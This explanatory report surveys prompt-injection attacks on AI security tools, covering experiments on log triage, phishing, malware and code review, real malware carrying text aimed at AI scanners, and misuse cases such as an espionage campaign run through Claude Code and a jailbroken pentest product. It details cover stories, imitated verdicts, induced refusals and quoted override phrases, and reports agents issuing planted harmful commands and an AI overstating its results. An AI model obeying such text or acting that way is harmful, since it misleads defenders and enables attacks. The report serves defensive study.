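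The model had to label the entry, summarise it or recommend a response. The attacker succeeded if the model labelled the entry benign or recommended doing nothing. For summaries, the attacker succeeded if the model accepted the planted text, left out the attack or concluded that the entry was benign.

The researchers ran every test under four set-ups. With no defence, the model received a one-line description of its role, followed by the log as plain text. In the structured prompt, they put tags around each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The keyword filter used the same prompt but first blanked out phrases typical of injection. Constrained output used the structured prompt without the filter and restricted the answer to one of three labels or a few prewritten sentences.

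The plain override never produced a benign label under any set-up, and its success rate on the other tasks never exceeded 15%. The disguised command failed everywhere. That says little about real encoding, because the command stayed readable behind its prefix. The other two kinds of text worked much better, as these success rates show:

| Task | Planted text | No defence | Structured prompt | Keyword filter | Constrained output |
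|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | False authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label | Imitated structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary | False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary | Imitated structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Response | False authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Response | Imitated structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

The structured prompt warned the model not to follow instructions in the data, and this removed most of the effect of false authority on labels. It did not change the effect of imitated structure on labels, and barely changed its effect on recommended responses. This fits what Ye and colleagues found about role markers, since a model may accept text that looks like the system's own output as genuine even when a tag marks it as something else.

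### Why summaries fail more than labels

Unlike a wrong label, a summary can mislead without stating anything false, by leaving out evidence or giving it the wrong emphasis. In Pandey and Bhujang's example, the summary described a log entry containing an obvious SQL injection as routine application traffic.

With imitated structure and no defence, 96% of summaries failed, but none counted as giving an explicit benign label. A monitoring program searching only for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of these failures.

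Part of the gap between labels and summaries comes from the scoring. A summary can fail in several ways and a label in only one, so the 96% and 17% figures aren't quite comparable. Deciding whether a summary has softened an attack also takes judgement, and Pandey and Bhujang report no human check of those scores. But the disguised command serves as a control. Summaries of entries containing it had a failure rate of zero under every set-up, so the imitated verdict caused the omissions, not a general tendency of GPT-4o mini to leave out attacks.

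### Why constrained output did worse on labels

False authority succeeded on 33% of labels under constrained output and 15% under the structured prompt alone. With 120 entries in each condition, the 18-point gap is too large to attribute to chance. The result is odd because constrained output is the structured prompt with an added restriction.

Pandey and Bhujang say that the restriction applies to the model's answer, after the model has already read the false claim. That explains why the restriction doesn't help, but not why it makes results worse. For that, they suggest that forcing the model to choose between two labels makes it more likely to label doubtful cases benign. They didn't test this, and their set-up allowed a third label, "suspicious".

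The cause may simply be the step that converts the model's answer into a single label. If the model hedges and mentions both the attack and the supposed clearance, that step may favour the label "benign". Comparing the model's original answers with the final labels would show whether this happens. Either way, a fixed answer format makes the output easier for other software to process and limits vague prose, but it doesn't make the verdict correct.

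Pandey and Bhujang call constrained output their strongest defence because attackers had the lowest average success rate against it, at 11.8%, compared with 13.2% against the keyword filter and 26.6% with no defence. These averages include two kinds of text that hardly ever worked. For false authority and imitated structure alone, the average was 50.5% with no defence, 33.2% with the structured prompt, 22.5% with the filter and 23.5% with constrained output. The filter and constrained output were therefore about equally effective against these two kinds of text, but nobody tested them together.

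Each condition included 80 harmless entries to reveal whether a defence worked by labelling everything malicious. The paper does not report false-alarm rates for these entries, so each defence's effect on false alarms is unknown.

### A simulator built on older findings

Pandey and Bhujang also wrote a program that simulates the model's answers, so that others could repeat the tests without paying for access. They based its success rates on earlier studies of prompt injection. The simulator predicted that 92% of plain overrides on undefended labels would succeed, but none did against the real model.

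The predictions were wrong by an average of 30 percentage points across all the label conditions, and their correlation with the real results was only 0.22. The correlation was 0.42 for summaries and 0.47 for recommended responses.

The earlier studies tested models that often followed a plain override. Developers have since had years to train models against this well-known attack, so those findings no longer predicted how this model would behave. The simulator was almost exactly right in one important case, predicting 95% for imitated structure on undefended summaries, but it underestimated how well that attack worked against the defences. A security team that tests mainly with old override phrases will make the same mistake, and may approve a tool that fails against a polite note from a fictitious administrator.

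The experiment has limits besides its old model and synthetic logs. The model had no tools for checking claims or taking actions, and nobody revised the planted text after seeing it fail. The confidence intervals cover only chance variation between log entries, not the effect of the wording chosen. Other experiments have removed some of these limits, mostly on other security tasks.

### Cover stories for phishing sites

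In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) tested four models on phishing websites, including the August 2025 version of GPT-5. They built imitation login pages for ten well-known brands, then made 2,000 versions by planting one of 25 messages in one of eight places on each page. Each model received the page's code, a screenshot and the address. Without planted text, every model recognised every page as phishing in five trials.

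With a short prompt, GPT-5 failed on 39.9% of the altered pages, and the other three models failed on between 65% and 85%. A more detailed prompt reduced GPT-5's failure rate to 10.1% but raised Grok 4 Fast's from 65.1% to 76.2%, so longer instructions do not reliably reduce failures.

These rates include refusals and wrongly formatted answers as well as false benign verdicts. Some messages were designed to cause the first two failures, for example by asking for a different output format or trying to trigger a safeguard. The most effective messages were designed to get a benign verdict by presenting the page as part of a university course, a research project or staff training. They succeeded 58.3% of the time on GPT-5 with the short prompt and 97.3% of the time on Grok 4 Fast.

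Like the false claim of clearance in a log, these messages gave an innocent explanation for the page's appearance and contained no instructions. The researchers used a fixed set of messages with no automated search, so the effect came from the wording.

Koide and colleagues repeated part of the test on 25 real phishing sites that all the models had classified correctly. GPT-5 failed on 52.0% of the altered pages with the short prompt and 20.9% with the detailed one, so the weakness also affects real sites. The rise over the made-up pages doesn't show that real sites are harder to judge, because this test used only three types of message, including the most effective one.

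Their defence combines warnings, a list of genuine brand addresses and a check of the answer's format. It cut GPT-5's failure rate on the imitation pages to 0.3%, but Llama 4 Maverick still failed on 61.7% of them. The warnings mention pretexts such as education and research, which were the attack's most effective wordings, so an attacker who knew of the defence would presumably try a different pretext.

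### Cover stories for malware

Choi and colleagues tried a more elaborate story on newer models. They added a small block of text that the computer never runs to 50 malicious Windows programs. The text described the program as part of a real company's endpoint security product, which watches a computer for intruders. Such products record keystrokes, inspect other programs and start automatically, as spyware does, so the story accounted for the features that made the file look malicious.

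Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 35 of the original files malicious. After the change, which contained no instructions, it labelled 30 of those 35 benign. When the researchers instead planted an explicit override in the same place, it labelled none of them benign.

The researchers also compared three versions of the story without the supporting false details. Calling the file an academic sample changed 14 of the 35 verdicts to benign, calling it part of an authorised security test changed 18, and the endpoint security story changed 29. All three present the file as well-intentioned, but only the last explains why the program needs its suspicious features. The full attack, which added matching version numbers, dates and file sizes, changed 30 verdicts in one run and 29 in another, so these details had no measurable effect on Gemini.

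The story also worked less well when it suited the programs less. A version of it produced 16 benign verdicts out of 40 on malicious Linux programs, many of which were written to take over routers and similar devices and so don't much resemble a security product.

GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 labelled none of the files benign. Choi and colleagues report that the attack still lowered the verdict on 71.4% of the Windows files for GPT and 42.9% for Claude, usually to "suspicious". Those figures need correcting because they compare each model's verdict on the changed file with Gemini's verdict on the original, not with the model's own. GPT-5.5 Pro rated nine files suspicious both before and after the change, and such files can count as downgraded even though the model's verdict stayed the same.

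The models' stated confidence is better evidence. The researchers compared it on the same files before and after adding the story. For files still labelled "malicious", it fell by an average of 0.07 for GPT and 0.02 for Claude on a scale from 0 to 1. Both drops are small but statistically significant. When Claude kept its verdict, its reasoning often treated the story as evidence of malice, since genuine products rarely contain passages that excuse what the product does.

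After modification, Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program, also missed 10 of the 39 files it had originally detected. Defender doesn't interpret the story in the additions, but they changed the files enough to disrupt its ordinary detection. The same modification therefore served as injection against the model and as evasion against the antivirus.

A prompt telling Gemini to treat text in the file as unproven claims reduced the number of malicious programs it judged benign from 29 to 15 out of 35. That is a large improvement, but the tool still misses too many to be relied on safely.

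### Agents that can run commands

A triage model with tools can do damage itself, not just mislead an analyst with a wrong verdict. Shah's LogJack test gave eight models access to cloud logs and let them issue commands, which the test program intercepted before they ran. The test used 32 planted texts, each recommending a harmful command, and ran five trials of each.

When the prompt allowed the model to fix problems, Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command word for word in 86% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 54%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. When the prompt told the model to report findings without fixing anything, Llama issued the command in 30% of trials and every other model in 2% or less.

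These rates measure harmful commands, so they can't be used as rates of false benign verdicts. The comparison between kinds of text applies better to those verdicts. GPT-4o ignored a planted text that openly announced an override but issued the command from one that resembled a routine repair note and cited an internal procedure, with the same result in all five trials of each. Security filters also missed harmful instructions written as ordinary log entries. Microsoft's caught one of the 32 texts and Google's none, though both caught them when Shah removed the surrounding log format.

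Shah also found that models could notice an injection and still issue dangerous commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the planted text in 72% of trials, but in 19% it issued a dangerous command other than the planted one, which it never did with harmless logs. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands in 16% of trials with planted text and 18% with harmless logs, so its overall rate is no evidence that the text influenced it. Its 9% rate of copying commands from the planted text is evidence of influence.

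### False reassurance about code

A model that reviews code can check many claims against the code, which should make it harder to mislead. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) examined whether models do this. They gave models C and C++ functions together with notes from a code-analysis program. Some notes falsely listed a missing safety check as present, and others falsely listed an existing check as missing. Liu and Gao always compared false notes with true notes about the same operations, so any difference came from the falsehood rather than the presence of a note.

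False reassurance lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by 11 percentage points for one model and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven others. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and often raised it. A model told that a check is missing tends to look for it and find it, while a model told that the check is present has less reason to look. This imbalance favours attackers, who want the assistant to miss vulnerabilities.

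The notes were dry, nobody had tailored them to the model, and their only persuasive feature was that they came from a trusted tool. They changed far fewer verdicts than the best attacks on code reviewers. *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026), a different study from the malware paper of the same name, used an attacker model to write and revise comments in vulnerable code. The attacker read the detector's explanation of why the code was unsafe, then invented a fact about another part of the software that would make the code safe. It had ten styles of comment and up to five rounds of revision, for a maximum of 60 comments on each vulnerability.

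Before the attack, the four detectors had each correctly flagged between 105 and 115 of the 125 vulnerable functions. With the comments, the attacker reversed 91% to 100% of those verdicts. A single fixed comment that simply stated the relevant value was safe reversed 3% to 17%.

That comparison changes several things at once, but other results in the paper help to separate their effects. Across the four detectors, the fixed comment succeeded about 9% of the time. A short note written to answer the detector's reasoning succeeded 32% of the time on the first attempt, so tailoring accounts for a large part of the gain. Most of the rest came from revision and the choice of ten styles.

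Imitating an authoritative source helped surprisingly little, and the argument in a comment seems to have mattered more than its supposed author. After revision, comments that imitated reports from analysis tools succeeded 70% to 74% of the time, compared with 69% for the plain note. An imitation of a careful security analysis did best, at 81%, and false test results did worst, at 46%. These figures mainly compare presentation, because the attacker could reuse arguments that had worked in other styles.

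The detectors in this study ran on small or old models, of which GPT-4o was the most capable. Liu and Gao cite a test by Thornton on 100 code samples, in which hostile comments had no significant effect on frontier models. That is a reason not to apply the 91–100% range to current models, but it doesn't rule out an effect. A test on 100 samples can miss a drop of several points, and non-adaptive comments often failed against the weaker detectors too.

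### Automated search against real code reviewers

In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested products that software projects use. They ran CodeRabbit, a commercial reviewer, on its maker's hosted service, and ran Claude Code on their own machine with review instructions from real projects. An attacker proposed changes that would reintroduce 33 known vulnerabilities that had already been fixed. The reviewer could look at the project's history, which recorded the original fix.

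The researchers first measured how models respond to being told that code is safe. When the prompt said that a file was free of a particular vulnerability type, GPT-4o mini's detection rate fell from 97% to 4%, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 96% to 89%. Under a neutral prompt, GPT-4o mini had also flagged 97% of repaired files, so it was not telling safe code from unsafe code even without the reassurance. The reassurance mostly made it stop flagging files.

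Ready-made claims of authority and correctness failed against the two products. With a neutral description, Claude Code rejected 16 of its 17 changes and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of 16. Across all combinations of the claims, only one rejection became an approval, and that approval did not recur in five repeat reviews. The claims sometimes backfired. In one case, Claude Code remarked that security engineers would not need to state their credentials in a code comment.

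The researchers then had a language model write a description that used the code itself to argue for the change. If the reviewer rejected it, the model read the review and rewrote the description to address each objection, up to ten times. All 17 changes got past Claude Code, and 15 of 16 got past CodeRabbit. Four of those 32 had already passed with the neutral description, three of them because of a fault in CodeRabbit, so the method overturned 28 of 29 rejections.

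Each round cost less than two dollars. One successful description included a bogus mathematical proof that nobody could bypass the project's access controls, and the reviewer gave the change full marks for security.

With the same number of reviews, resubmitting the neutral version or generating new descriptions without feedback did much worse, so repeated attempts alone don't explain the result. The search for persuasive arguments worked because the attacker learned from each review which objection to answer next.

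The attacker can do all this on a private copy of the project, but the finished version may still be rejected. When the researchers resubmitted the successful changes, Claude Code approved them 76% of the time and CodeRabbit 66%. The one change that never passed would have let outsiders run their own code through a function well known for that risk. CodeRabbit flagged the function in every round, whatever the description said about it.

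## Malware that contains text for AI analysts

Researchers planted the text in all of those experiments, but attackers have been adding similar text to real malware since at least January 2025. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes 84 samples from four malware families that Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected between then and July 2026. Each sample contains sentences meant for a language model that might analyse it.

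Some malware authors want the model to wrongly judge the malware benign, and some want it to refuse the analysis. Others try to add so much filler that the malicious part doesn't fit in the model's context.

### GuardBreaker

In August 2026, the security company ESET reported an attempt to trigger an AI refusal during an attack on a target in Ukraine. ESET's *GuardBreaker*, published in September, attributes the attack to UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group. The group used a script in VBScript, an old Windows scripting language, to download and install MATCHBOIL. Only this group uses MATCHBOIL, which loads more malware onto the machine. Markovic (2026), in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety*, adds that the group usually targets transport and energy. It has also passed targets to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence.

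The script contains a comment, which is text that the computer skips when it runs a program. Programmers normally use comments to explain their code, but this one asks for help making a nuclear weapon. ESET concludes that the attackers wanted an AI scanner to react to the forbidden request and stop inspecting the script. It named the technique GuardBreaker, although the attack depends on the guardrail working. The intended sequence is roughly this:

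1. The scanner puts the script into the model's input, after an instruction to look for malicious behaviour.
2. The model treats the comment as a request addressed to it.
3. Because of its refusal training, the model declines.
4. The scanner receives a refusal instead of a verdict, and nobody learns what the rest of the script does.

A separate filter on the model's input could have the same effect by blocking the script before the model received it.

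ESET describes the scanner as stopping before it reaches the malicious code. That is literally true only if the tool feeds the file to the model in pieces. A model that receives the whole script at once processes all of it before answering, so a model that refuses has still processed the malicious code, but its answer contains no analysis.

The model's mistake is in the second step, as in any indirect prompt injection. In the third step, it does what its developer trained it to do. An induced refusal is therefore much easier to write than a jailbreak, because the attacker can use the plainest forbidden request they can think of and doesn't have to find wording that gets past refusal training.

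But a capable model may recognise that a comment in a suspicious file isn't a request from its user, and analyse the script anyway. Neither ESET nor Markovic names a product that refused to analyse this script. If a model did refuse, an analyst who had asked about a script and got a reply about nuclear weapons would probably open the file. The attack therefore works best against an automated pipeline that passes any file the model refuses to analyse.

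ESET suggests that attackers could also disguise malicious code as confidential information. This would exploit a different safeguard in the same way if the model declined to examine private data.

### The Hades packages

An earlier campaign, called Hades, used a much longer text. In June 2026, the attackers published malicious packages on PyPI, the public library from which Python programmers install other people's code. The packages stole passwords and access tokens, including tokens for publishing packages, so the malware could spread from one programmer's computer to many others.

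The main malicious file opens with a long comment. *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers*, by Socket, a company that scans software packages, describes the comment as fake system instructions and content meant to trigger a model's safety policies. Socket concludes that the attackers wanted the model to refuse. Endor Labs, another security company, examined the file in version 0.8.101 of ensmallen, a machine-learning package. The comment takes up the first 99 lines, and all the malicious code is on line 101. The comment is written as a classified briefing, tells the model it is operating without restrictions, and asks for instructions for making biological and nuclear weapons.

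This text looks like a clumsy jailbreak of a kind that models have long refused. The attackers presumably hoped models would refuse it. They might gain even if the jailbreak worked, because the model would then be writing about weapons instead of describing the package.

StepSecurity, which protects the systems that build software, gives a different account of the same version of ensmallen. It says the text contains instructions for the model to ignore the code, classify the package as clean and write a reassuring report. The Hacker News (2026) also describes the text as an attempt to get the package classified as safe.

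The comment may do both, or the two companies may have been describing different files. The difference between the two effects matters to a defender, because a program that watches for refusals would not notice a false report that the package is clean. The companies also disagree about how the malware starts. StepSecurity says the trigger is in the package's opening Python file, which Endor Labs says the attackers did not modify.

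Neither Socket nor StepSecurity names a scanner that failed. Socket says the comment can disrupt "weak pipelines" that pass the start of a file to a model without isolating it as untrusted data, but that ordinary detection rules still work. StepSecurity says scanners without such isolation "can be coerced" into a wrong verdict. Press coverage was less careful. The Tom's Hardware headline, *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*, states the effect as fact, while the article says only that the text "might" stop cursory checks.

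Socket's AI scanner identified another package from the campaign as malicious, but that package lacked the file with the comment, so the result does not show whether the comment would have affected the scanner.

The wider campaign had also spread without text aimed at AI scanners. Zscaler, a security company, compared three of the campaign's waves and found such text only in Hades. Nobody has shown that adding it helped the malware survive longer.

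StepSecurity found that the malware also looks for the settings files of 14 AI coding assistants and adds instructions or commands that make the assistant start the malware when a programmer opens the project. The attackers evidently knew that AI tools can act on text they find in files, so the opening comment is unlikely to be a joke or a leftover.

### Filler that exhausts the context

ESET also cites a malicious package on npm, JavaScript's equivalent of PyPI. Its main file repeats a short, chatbot-style phrase of agreement tens of thousands of times before the malicious script begins. The aim was to fill the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once.

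If the phrase is five tokens long, for example, 40,000 copies fill a window of 200,000 tokens. A tool that cuts the file off at that limit would give the model only filler. A tool that splits the file into sections would eventually reach the script, though at a higher cost. According to Socket, the package also contained injected instructions and comments meant to trigger safety rules, so its author seems to have tried to get all three results with one file.

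The filler itself is closer to ordinary evasion than to prompt injection, because it doesn't need the model to accept a claim or follow an instruction. It would also defeat a simple pattern scanner that reads only the first part of each file.

Large amounts of ordinary code can also hide a few malicious lines, so an attacker may not need special filler. Cloudflare's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) describes tests in which models caught only 12–18% of malicious scripts larger than three megabytes, with or without planted comments. The Hades file that Endor Labs examined was 5.4 megabytes, so its size may have been a bigger obstacle for an AI scanner than its opening comment.

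### Earlier attempts at a benign verdict

The oldest case in Fetterman's collection is FRUITSHELL, a short script from January 2025 that gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. A two-line comment at the top tells language models that they do not need to analyse the file and claims that it only generates prime numbers. Nothing in the script does this, so a model could detect the false claim by comparing the comment with the code.

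Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine unrelated scripts by at least four attackers. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) reports that Talos traced one evasion text, probably this one, to a named red-team instructor, who teaches authorised testers to attack systems. Expert Insights' *New AI-Enabled Malware Adapts Its Behavior Mid-Attack*, citing Google, describes FRUITSHELL as publicly available, so anyone could have copied the comment from it.

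In June 2025, Check Point Research's *In the Wild* described a Windows program that its author had named Skynet. The program contains text instructing any language model analyzing it to ignore its earlier instructions, act as a calculator and report that it has found no malware. Check Point gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and neither followed the planted instructions.

Computing's *New malware discovered that tries to manipulate AI into declaring it harmless* repeats Check Point's claim that Skynet was the first documented case of malware built to manipulate AI security tools. FRUITSHELL appears to be about five months older, though Check Point may still have been the first to publish. Skynet barely worked. It printed the data it collected on the screen instead of sending it to anyone, and Check Point thought it might be an experiment. The company said it could only speculate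 about why the malware's author had included the text.

Koi Security found a different attempt in an npm package that imitated a popular tool for checking code. The package stole passwords and keys from programmers' machines. It also contained unused text with an instruction for the reader to forget everything it knew, followed by a claim that the code was legitimate and had passed tests in an internal environment.

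According to The Hacker News (2025), the package had been on npm since February 2024 and had 18,988 downloads when the finding became public in December 2025. Koi's account gives a simpler explanation than the planted text for why the package stayed there so long. Another scanner had flagged an earlier version as malicious in February 2024, but npm did not remove the package, and the vulnerability databases never flagged the later versions. Koi says it does not know whether the text fooled any tool. Koi's own scanner, which checks for attempts to manipulate AI tools, detected the text.

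Cloudflare found the most elaborate attempt during routine analysis in March 2026, in a script that a customer was running on its network. The script ran a service for disguising internet traffic, so this was abuse of a hosting platform rather than malware in the usual sense. Thousands of lines of notices to AI reviewers, repeated in several languages, described the code as private, legitimate and in line with good practice. Cloudflare treated the notices as a sign of deception.

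### Evidence of intent and evidence of effect

| Case | Intended result | What is known about the effect |
|---|---|---|
| FRUITSHELL, 2025 | False benign verdict | Other attackers copied the text, which doesn't show that it worked |
| Skynet, 2025 | False benign verdict | Failed on two models |
| Imitation coding tool on npm, 2025 | False benign verdict | Triggered the scanner that found it |
| Script on Cloudflare's network, 2026 | False benign verdict | Cloudflare noticed the notices |
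| Hades, 2026 | Induced refusal, false benign verdict or both | No named product known to have failed |
| Flooded npm package, 2026 | Exhausted context, with the other two | No named product known to have failed |
| GuardBreaker, 2026 | Induced refusal | No named product known to have failed |

In most of these cases the text makes the intent clear, because a comment addressed to an AI reviewer has no other plausible use. It doesn't show that the attacker knew which tools the victim used. ESET says the GuardBreaker comment suggests that UAC-0099 considered that the target's defences might include an AI system. This fits the group's habits, since some of its other malware checks whether an analyst's tools are running. But the comment takes almost no effort to add, so the group may have included it just in case.

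None of these cases shows that the planted text worked. That would require a record of a real scanner passing or refusing the file, and a second run in which the same scanner caught the file without the text. The closest to a general estimate is Fetterman's report that the most effective techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. That figure excludes less effective techniques and comes from tests, so it can't be used as a success rate against products in use.

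The lack of known failures is also weak evidence that the text never works, because all of these cases became public when somebody found the malware. If a planted text persuaded a scanner to pass a file and nobody checked the file again, no company would have reported it. A vendor that discovered such a failure in its own product would have little reason to publicise it.

### Signs of persuasion and automated search

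Several of the texts contain a little persuasion, though GuardBreaker's contains none. The text in the imitation coding tool cites an unnamed internal test, much like the false claims of clearance in Pandey and Bhujang's logs, and the notices on Cloudflare's network appeal to good practice. The Hades text borrows the authority of system instructions and a classified briefing, but if it is meant to trigger a refusal, that authority mainly makes the request look dangerous.

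None of these texts explains the code's suspicious features, which is what made the strongest experimental attacks work, including Choi and colleagues' cover story on Gemini. FRUITSHELL's comment describes a program that does something entirely different, and the notices on Cloudflare's network are vague enough to fit almost any script.

They also don't look like the products of an automated search. A search guided by a scanner's answers would tend to produce many versions and drop the ones that failed. The FRUITSHELL comment spread unchanged for more than a year. Skynet's text is full of errors and failed on both models that Check Point tried. In Cloudflare's tests, a small number of notices could lower detection, while very large numbers made most models suspicious. An attacker who had run similar tests would probably have used far fewer notices. The translations suggest that the author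 used a program to help with the writing, which doesn't require testing against a scanner.

Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) describes an attacker who used AI tools and automated testing to refine malware against the products that protect individual computers, but the report does not discuss text written for AI analysts.

The known cases may also be cruder than the unknown ones. Fetterman's category covers malware with embedded instructions meant to influence automated analysis, and he argues that defenders can always detect such text because it has to be readable. His argument holds for a comment addressed to an AI reviewer, but Choi and colleagues' cover story contained no instructions and never mentioned a model. In an automated search, it would look like the product information in most legitimate software.

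## Security assistants misused by the people who prompt them

Some users of a security assistant want help with an attack. Unlike someone who plants text to mislead the assistant, they can talk to it directly, and many of the requests they need to make are ones the product is meant to answer.

### The same words from two people

Suppose two people each give a code-review assistant the source code of a hospital's booking system and ask it to find and fix any security flaws. One works for the hospital, and the other has stolen the code and wants the patients' records. The assistant receives the same input from both, so apart from randomness in its wording, it gives both the same answer and can't help the employee while refusing the thief.

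A repair is useful to the thief too, because it shows where the flaw was. Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes use a public report or a security patch to build an exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw. The two users' needs differ only at the next step, when the employee installs the repair and the thief starts work on an exploit. People in the field call this kind of request dual-use.

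The employee could add that she is authorised to test the system. How much this should reassure the model depends on how often attackers make the same claim:

odds that the sender is a defender, after the claim = odds before it × (share of defenders who make the claim ÷ share of attackers who make it)

If 99 of every 100 senders are defenders, the odds that a given sender is a defender are 99 to 1. If half the defenders and half the attackers claim authority, the odds stay the same for senders who make the claim. If half the defenders and all the attackers claim it, the odds fall to 49.5 to 1, so the claim counts slightly against the sender. Attackers have every reason to make the claim because typing it takes almost no effort. Most people who claim to be defenders are telling the truth, but only because most users are defenders. Such claims still often influence models, as Meincke and colleagues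 found when they replaced a stranger with a famous scientist in their prompts.

To tell the two users apart, the vendor needs evidence that the thief can't produce just by writing a prompt, such as a verified identity, a contract with the hospital or proof of control over the system. The vendor can also monitor each account's later requests.

### Where Anthropic draws the line

In July 2026, Anthropic published the rules for the cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time. The filters sort requests into four categories.

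| Category | Examples | What the filters should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, writing or improving malware, evading antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to "known good actors" |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
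| Benign use | Analysing logs, taking malware apart, fixing known flaws | Allow |

Alert triage and malware analysis are in the benign category, so the filters should leave most work by security assistants alone. The difficult category is high-risk dual use, which includes penetration testing, where a company pays people to break into its own systems. Anthropic says the legitimate cases differ from the harmful ones in who is doing the work and with what authorisation, but a filter that has only the conversation can't check either.

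The categories also don't divide cleanly into attack and defence. Anthropic blocks some techniques, including ways of evading detection, because of the harm they can do, though it admits that defenders regularly use them.

The rule on finding flaws is even harder to apply because it depends on how difficult the flaw is to find, which nobody knows until someone has found it. A request to review some code looks the same whether the code contains a beginner's mistake or a flaw that only a few experts would notice. A filter could check the model's answer instead, but it would then need data on what every rival model can find.

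### An espionage campaign that claimed to be a test

Anthropic disclosed the best-known case of this misuse in November 2025. It said that a group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the group was sponsored by the Chinese state, and estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at only a few important decisions.

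The operators claimed to work for a legitimate cybersecurity firm and told Claude that it was taking part in defensive testing. A real testing firm would have sent much the same requests, but it would also have had a contract with each target. Claude could not tell from the conversation whether such contracts existed.

Refusal training didn't stop the campaign because each task looked like ordinary technical work and the false story gave an innocent reason for it. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025 by monitoring accounts, which can reveal patterns across many requests that aren't visible in a single one. But monitoring detects misuse only after it has begun, and by then the group had already broken into at least one target.

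Almost everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which sells the model and has a commercial interest in showing that it watches for abuse. The 80–90% figure is its own estimate. The company also reported that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, a failure it would have little reason to invent. The operators therefore had to check Claude's results, as a legitimate security team would.

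### A penetration-testing product built on jailbroken models

*Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes research into a single seller with a very small budget by Cato CTRL, the research unit of the security company Cato Networks. On 31 March 2026, someone using the name Trim posted a guide on a Russian-language forum describing six ways to bypass the safeguards on Claude Opus models. On 21 June, Trim returned with a product called AI Pentest Checker.

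According to the advertisement, the product scans a website for flaws and produces a report in under ten minutes. It combines 14 ordinary scanning tools with two language models. Claude Opus 4.8 works on the most serious flaws, and GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, writes the report on how to exploit them. Trim offered free access to the first 50 testers.

An honest website owner could use the same service, but the forum where Trim sold it and the jailbreaks inside it make it suspicious. At least one of the six methods depends on appearing to be a professional with a legitimate reason to ask, much as the espionage group did, so refusal training had the same weakness in both cases. The weakness in account controls was simpler. Trim claimed to have bought access to Claude from a reseller on Telegram for $4. If so, any check Anthropic had made on the original account holder did not cover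 the person now using the account.

These claims come from the seller. Mascellino names no victim or paying customer and cites no test to support one method's supposed 90% success rate. Trim also said that part of the product's prompt came from a leaked Fable 5 system prompt. Cato thinks that knowing a system prompt's exact wording helps an attacker work around each rule in it. Anthropic doesn't consider the exposure of system prompts a cybersecurity risk and publishes its own, so the leak may have been worth less than the advertisement implied.

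### The US action on Fable and Mythos

The largest dispute over a jailbreak so far began with a request to repair code. Anthropic's Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, which has the same underlying abilities but fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work. The US Commerce Department restricted access to both models on 12 June 2026, shortly after their release.

The Commerce Department imposed the controls through an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence it would not otherwise need. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls extending export controls to AI models and access to them unprecedented. The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could access Fable or Mythos, wherever that person was.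 Anthropic had no quick way to tell its American users from the rest, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available, and nine days later Trim advertised the product built on Opus.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials believed they had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable. The officials' public explanations were broader. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export control bureau, defended the letter at a congressional hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). Asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, he said, "It wasn't based on a phone call," but would neither confirm nor deny the report. He said the decision rested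 on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that another part of the department does such assessments. He also said the letter had not gone through a review by other agencies and had not needed one.

On 12 June, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence from the government. The company described the technique as essentially asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic had also seen a demonstration in which the model found a few minor flaws that were already public. The underlying report came from researchers at Amazon. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* adds that the model provided an exploit in one case.

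Anthropic replied that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any jailbreak. It said that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours testing without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful help. It doubted that any developer could prevent every narrow jailbreak, and argued that if the government made every developer withdraw a model over one, nearly all new releases would stop. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

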